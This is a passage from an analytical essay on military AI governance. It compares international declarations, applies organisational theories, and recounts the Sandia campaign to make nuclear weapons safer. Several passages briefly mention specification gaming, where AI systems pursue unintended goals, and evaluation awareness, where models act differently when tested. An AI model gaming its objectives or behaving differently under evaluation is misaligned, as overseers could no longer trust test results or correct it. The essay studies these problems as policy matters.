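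In October 2025 Reuters described a planning system from Xi'an Technological University, based on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Its developers said it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. This comparison doesn't show how many of the assessments were right, or how the system would perform against an enemy who behaved unlike those in its scenarios. Hegseth's metrics for AI adoption don't measure these things either.

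### Joint texts

Several international texts cover military AI, but none is legally binding. They differ most in whether they call for reliable systems, human control, or both.

| Text | Reliability | Human control or involvement | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Names unreliability as a concern | Names human involvement as a concern | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
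| Political Declaration, final version of November 2023 | Calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life | No general human-control rule; asks senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses | More than 50 states, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China, Russia or India |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Calls for safeguards against malfunctions | Calls for appropriate human involvement, and for human control in nuclear decisions | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
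| Summit document, A Coruña, February 2026 | Calls for risk assessments and robust testing | Affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China |
| US and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | None reported | Both accounts mention it, in different terms | The United States and China, with no joint text |

The Political Declaration, an American initiative, has the most detailed reliability provisions. It says states should test the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of military AI within well-defined uses. That phrase is the Pentagon's wording and again omits robustness. If a system keeps learning, states should check that its critical safety features have not deteriorated. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. An early version called for human control over nuclear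 decisions, but the final one does not.

The other three documents come from a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Support fell as the texts became more specific, from about 60 states in 2023 to 35 in 2026. The greater detail may have discouraged some governments, but the United States also changed presidents between the second and third summits, so the cause is unclear from the numbers alone. None of the texts creates an inspector or requires states to publish test results, and a government can sign one without changing any of its projects.

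The United States and China have found it easier to agree on human control. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

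Even in Bessent's version, the promise covers who takes part in a decision but not whether the information behind it is sound. The Minab strike would have complied with it if Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision.

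## Why are some concerns taken up and others ignored?

Governments are more willing to promise that a person will make the final decision than to accept a maximum error rate for the machine advising that person. Researchers who study organisations have several explanations for preferences like this. They developed most of these explanations by studying other subjects, such as arms control and company laboratories, but each implies a prediction that could be tested against the military record.

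### Four explanations

The political scientist Peter Haas argued in the *Introduction* to a 1992 issue of *International Organization* that officials facing an uncertain technical problem turn to specialists, whose description of the problem can shape what the officials want. A concern should therefore advance fastest when officials are unsure and experts agree. Haas would be wrong if concerns that divided the experts advanced just as fast.

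The experts need not agree on everything. Adler (1992) suggested that the specialists who promoted nuclear arms control were several factions with some common ground against their rivals. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that most later research had looked only at groups of scientists, usually in single case studies. A case study of experts winning an argument can't show how often united experts lose one.

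In Essence of Decision (1971), Graham Allison argued that large organisations mostly act through routines they already have, and that policy often results from bargaining between officials who each see the problem from their own office's perspective. Morton Halperin added in Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy (1974) that an office defends its budget and the missions its members consider central. On this view, a concern is taken up if it fits an existing routine or helps an office do what it already wants to do. This explanation would be wrong if offices often gave up money or a favoured mission for a concern that nobody had forced on them.

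The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt some formal structures because outsiders expect them. The structures bring legitimacy and resources, while the daily work continues much as before. They called this separation decoupling. If they are right, rules will multiply where outsiders can see them, but practice will change little. Projects that clearly changed after a new rule would be evidence against their argument.

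Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a company needs related knowledge of its own before it can recognise and use other people's research, an ability they called absorptive capacity. A military planning office that made good use of safety research without any staff who understood it would contradict their argument. If an office had such staff and still did nothing, that would show only that understanding is not enough.

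### Can people run complex weapons safely?

A separate dispute is whether safety measures can work even when an organisation takes them seriously. Charles Perrow argued in Normal Accidents (1984) that in some technologies, parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Managing them requires central control to contain fast-spreading trouble and local freedom to respond to the unforeseen. No organisation can fully provide both, so Perrow considered some accidents unavoidable. Scott Sagan examined close calls in America's nuclear forces in The Limits of Safety (1993) and concluded that the record fitted Perrow's pessimism better than the more hopeful alternative.

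That alternative came from researchers who studied "high-reliability organisations", such as the crews of American aircraft carriers. These crews did dangerous work with few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to constant learning from mistakes, deference to experienced people, and authority that moved to whoever understood the problem. The two schools are hard to test against each other because a Perrow supporter can call any accident inevitable, while an opponent can blame the same accident on a poor safety culture.

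In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that both schools start too late, because they study weapons already in use. Contractors write most military software, usually following the waterfall model, a fixed sequence from requirements to design, testing and delivery. Users give feedback near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding therefore expects accidents to come from known faults that nobody fixed in time.

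One of Ding's cases is the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was rising or falling, so operators in the middle of a fight had to compare readings taken at different times. An engineer at RCA, which built the system, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. The official 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

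The Patriot air-defence system is an even better example of a known fault left uncorrected. Three of its 12 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war were friendly-fire incidents. Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, but the Army had neither fixed the fault nor covered it in operators' training. One of the three incidents fits Perrow's account better, because radars operating close together produced false missile tracks that testers would have had trouble foreseeing.

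Ding chose three accidents and one success, all American. The study includes no waterfall projects that avoided accidents, so it cannot show how much the method raises the risk. The success was a flight-planning tool for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers repaired it within 12 hours with help from users. The case covers one mission, and a mistake in the tool would have been less deadly than one in a missile battery.

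Talking to users early might also have revealed that some staff wrongly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. But users notice a confusing screen much sooner than they notice a rare misidentification.

### The campaign to make nuclear weapons safer

The campaign by American engineers to prevent nuclear weapons from detonating by accident is a well-documented precedent. The engineers had found a technical fault and designed a remedy by 1972, but one of the most worrying weapons stayed on alert until 1990. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) is an insider's account of the campaign. William Stevens was the first head of the nuclear safety department at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. He had strong opinions, but official documents confirm the main events.

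The campaign began with an ambiguous safety requirement. In the 1960s, a typical requirement was that the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation should not exceed 1 in a million, without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. If it meant per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons would have had a total risk of about 1 in 100. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the civilian agency that built the weapons, thought no politician could accept that risk.

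In March 1968, two months after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, Walske issued new safety criteria for nuclear weapons. In normal conditions, the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion over a warhead's lifetime, or 1 in 100,000 for 10,000 weapons. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed 1 in a million per accident. The criteria covered only future designs. Walske wrote that he expected them to add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons, which probably made them easy to accept.

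Sandia's engineers then studied what accidents do to a weapon's electrical parts. They found that charred plastic or melted solder could carry current around a safety switch, and that stray voltages could operate the switch itself. By 1972 they had a better design, in which two "strong links" block the path to the detonators until one receives a coded signal from the crew and the other senses the motion of a real flight. A "weak link" fails early in a fire and leaves the weapon unable to detonate. The first bomb with this system entered the stockpile in 1977.

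Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, concluded that the older bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk and should be modified. In February 1974, reactions among Sandia's managers ranged from indifference to open opposition. Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, briefed the general in charge of the weapons programme that April, but the general took no action.

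On 15 November 1974 Fowler put the warning in a letter to the general, writing that every aircraft-delivered weapon in the stockpile fell short in abnormal conditions. He proposed retiring or modifying seven types and replacing four more over the next decade. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reprints the letter. Stevens adds that Sandia wanted the Secretary of Defense to know the risk of keeping these weapons on alert in the meantime. The main response was a series of safety studies, which Stevens regarded as delaying tactics.

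A planning paper of April 1975, reprinted with Fowler's letter, presented safety as a way to keep nuclear weapons usable. It warned that uncorrected faults could lead to restrictions that would weaken deterrence. This argument did not produce quick results, and modifications to existing weapons began only in 1984. The CDAO later made a similar case for Responsible AI.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, confirms several reasons for the delay. The table combines these reasons with Stevens's account.

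| What slowed the changes | Evidence | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications competed with new weapons for money | The Drell panel found that new weapons had priority | Offices protect their missions and budgets |
| Changing a weapon implied that its designers had made a mistake | Two Sandia vice-presidents used this argument in 1974 | Offices protect their reputations |
| The customer dominated the safety reviews | Most members of the review groups usually reported to the service that would use the weapon | Offices protect their missions and budgets |
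| The 1968 criteria covered new designs | Older weapons that did not meet them stayed in service | Formal rules can leave practice unchanged |
| The Energy Department's weapons programme lacked a permanent head | The post was empty or had an acting head for more than three years before October 1990 | Organisations need people who can use expert advice |

The best explanation is that safety advanced quickly when it could be part of a new weapon, but slowly when it took money from one. Ignorance was not the main obstacle, since Sandia's engineers had shown their burnt circuit boards to about 800 people from outside the laboratory by mid-1985 and had briefed some 5,000 people in all by 1990. Absorptive capacity was needed to discover the fault, but it did not get the weapons changed. Decoupling also explains only part of the record, because the engineers did change the new bombs.

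The expert networks that Haas described became important later. In 1985 a presidential task group complained about the delays. In 1988 a second review, led by Gordon Moe, warned that attention to safety had waned. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn heard Peurifoy's briefing during a visit to Sandia and offered to raise the matter with the new Energy Secretary, James Watkins. Moe then briefed both Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney.

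The argument became public in spring 1990, when the directors of the three weapons laboratories told Congress they were concerned about SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers kept ready to take off. In May the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert. In June Cheney took it off alert temporarily. A joint study by the two departments confirmed in July that its safety was inadequate, and Cheney made the removal permanent in December, shortly before the Drell panel reported.

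Stevens credited persistence, luck, knowledge of how the system worked and a leak to the press. The House Armed Services Committee panel pointed to the end of the Cold War, which had reduced the military need for such weapons. Both happened at once, so nobody can tell whether Cheney would have made the same decision in 1980 on the same evidence.

The panel recommended modern electrical safety systems for every weapon, and explosives that resist fire and impact for those carried on aircraft. *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, a 1991 report to Congress, graded every weapon type from A to D. Two months after its public release, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts to the arsenal. The United States scrapped many older weapons instead of modifying them, and much of the improvement in safety came from these retirements.

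The nuclear case differs from military AI in two notable ways. Walske's criteria gave engineers a numerical standard that older weapons could fail, whereas the Pentagon has no general maximum error rate for AI. Sandia's engineers also worked for a separate civilian department that shared legal responsibility for the weapons. Their views could therefore reach a cabinet secretary who did not answer to the Secretary of Defense, a route the CDAO's safety staff do not have.

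Waiting for a replacement is easier to justify with software, however, because a new model is released every few months, though the new model must not have the same fault. Sandia's vice-presidents had argued that new weapons would soon replace the old ones, but that was a poor reason to wait because a missile could serve for almost two decades.

### Why did fooled sensors get research money first?

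DARPA began funding defences against deliberate deception through GARD in 2019, but did not fund research on specification gaming until AI Forge in 2026. Halperin gives the most obvious explanation, which is that deceiving an enemy's sensors and protecting one's own is ordinary military work. It also involves an opponent whom officials can describe in a budget request, whereas no enemy is involved when a system pursues the wrong objective.

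The involvement of an enemy does not fully explain which concerns are taken up. Directive 3000.09 requires action on distribution shift, which often has no enemy behind it, as well as on adversarial attack. By 2017, before GARD, DARPA had also started a programme on explainable AI, which addresses opacity rather than attacks.

Allison's point about routines fits this record better. Military testers have always tried equipment in bad weather and against decoys, so they can test for distribution shift and adversarial examples by extending tests they already know how to run. They have no equally familiar test for whether a machine has learned the wrong goal. Britain's JSP 936 supports this reading. Its rule about the intent of a requirement extends an older engineering routine and comes close to covering specification gaming without naming it.

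Haas's explanation, which emphasizes expert agreement, also fits. By 2017 experts broadly agreed that small changes to an image could fool a neural network. They agreed much less about machines with unintended goals, and the false drone story of 2023 did not help build agreement.

Cohen and Levinthal would look at who could use the research. In the late 2010s much of the Pentagon's practical AI work involved recognising objects in images, so its specialists could see at once why a sticker that misled an image classifier mattered. Specification gaming is most obvious in systems that choose their own actions, and the Pentagon had few of those. By 2026 it was buying AI agents, which have this problem, and that alone may explain why specification gaming attracted money.

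All these explanations predict that adversarial examples would come first, so the order of events doesn't show which is right. A concern that fitted only one explanation would be more informative, and evaluation awareness may become one. Researchers have measured it repeatedly and the Pentagon is buying models that have it, but no enemy causes it and testers have no routine for it. If it soon gets its own military test programme, expert agreement and practical need will look more important than mission and routine. If it remains one problem on AI Forge's list while money for defences against deception grows, Allison and Halperin's explanation will be better supported.

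### Why did principles outrun staffing?

The Pentagon adopted its AI principles within months of receiving them, but six years later most positions in the division meant to support their use were vacant. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that organizations adopt formal structures to look legitimate to outsiders, even when their daily work does not follow them. Protesting technology workers, allied governments and members of Congress could all read the principles, but they could not see the vacancies until GAO asked about them. GAO's survey fits the same pattern, since more projects had taken steps on governance than had identified operational risks.

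The spread of similar principles through NATO and several governments also resembles what Meyer and Rowan described, but is weaker evidence than it seems. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of later research, explains that many scholars had treated similarity between organisations as the reason practices spread, when in the original theory it was the result. Governments may have copied each other to look responsible, but they may also have asked the same experts about the same problem and received the same advice.

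A plainer explanation is that a Secretary can sign a page of principles quickly, but an office needs time to find specialists who will accept government pay and wait for a security clearance. British defence organisations reported the same difficulty, although their AI rules are compulsory. A real shortage of specialists therefore probably explains part of the American gap, and such a shortage can occur even when leaders sincerely want the work done.

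Hegseth cut the Pentagon's central test office to speed up the delivery of weapons. The office already had experienced staff, so a shortage of them cannot explain the cut. It was a decision about priorities, as Halperin would expect when safety work competes with a leader's main aim.

The Responsible AI Division is harder to classify. The restructuring that delayed its hiring was partly an obstacle and partly the leadership's own choice. Recruitment records could help separate the two. If the CDAO advertised the posts and found nobody suitable, the cause was a shortage of candidates. If it never advertised them, the cause was a lack of interest, though the records would not show whether the principles had been mainly for show from the start. Some officials probably believed in the principles while others wanted the good publicity, and both groups could support the same text.

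The January 2026 strategy is another small test. Hegseth gave Responsible AI a new meaning but left the five principles in place. Decoupling would explain why, since there is no need to remove a formal text that changes little in practice, but so would simple inattention.

### Why could leaders reverse guidance but not statute?

Some concerns are taken up and others ignored mainly because a memorandum is easier to undo than a statute. A Secretary or a president can cancel a memorandum alone, as Trump did with Biden's, whereas changing a statute normally takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature.

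This comparison overstates the advantage of statutes, however. Congress tends to legislate on matters that already have wide support, so its measures may last partly because few people want to repeal them. The AI sections of the 2026 authorisation act are also only a year old, and some of their most demanding deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028. Nobody has yet had to choose between following the required assessment framework and fielding a system that a commander urgently wants.

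The theories are more useful for explaining what happens to a law after it passes. Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council by law in 1986 and told it to consider safety problems in existing weapons, but SRAM-A stayed on alert for more than three years afterwards. Two of the council's three members came from the Pentagon, which also used the weapons. The law guaranteed that the council would discuss safety but not that it would give it priority. The House Armed Services Committee panel therefore wanted the Energy Department's representative to chair the council whenever it dealt with safety. It also wanted a weapon's supporters to have to prove it was safe, rather than critics having to prove it was unsafe.

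Congress had also created the Pentagon's test office by law, so Hegseth could not abolish it on his own, but he did not need a vote to remove about half of its government staff.
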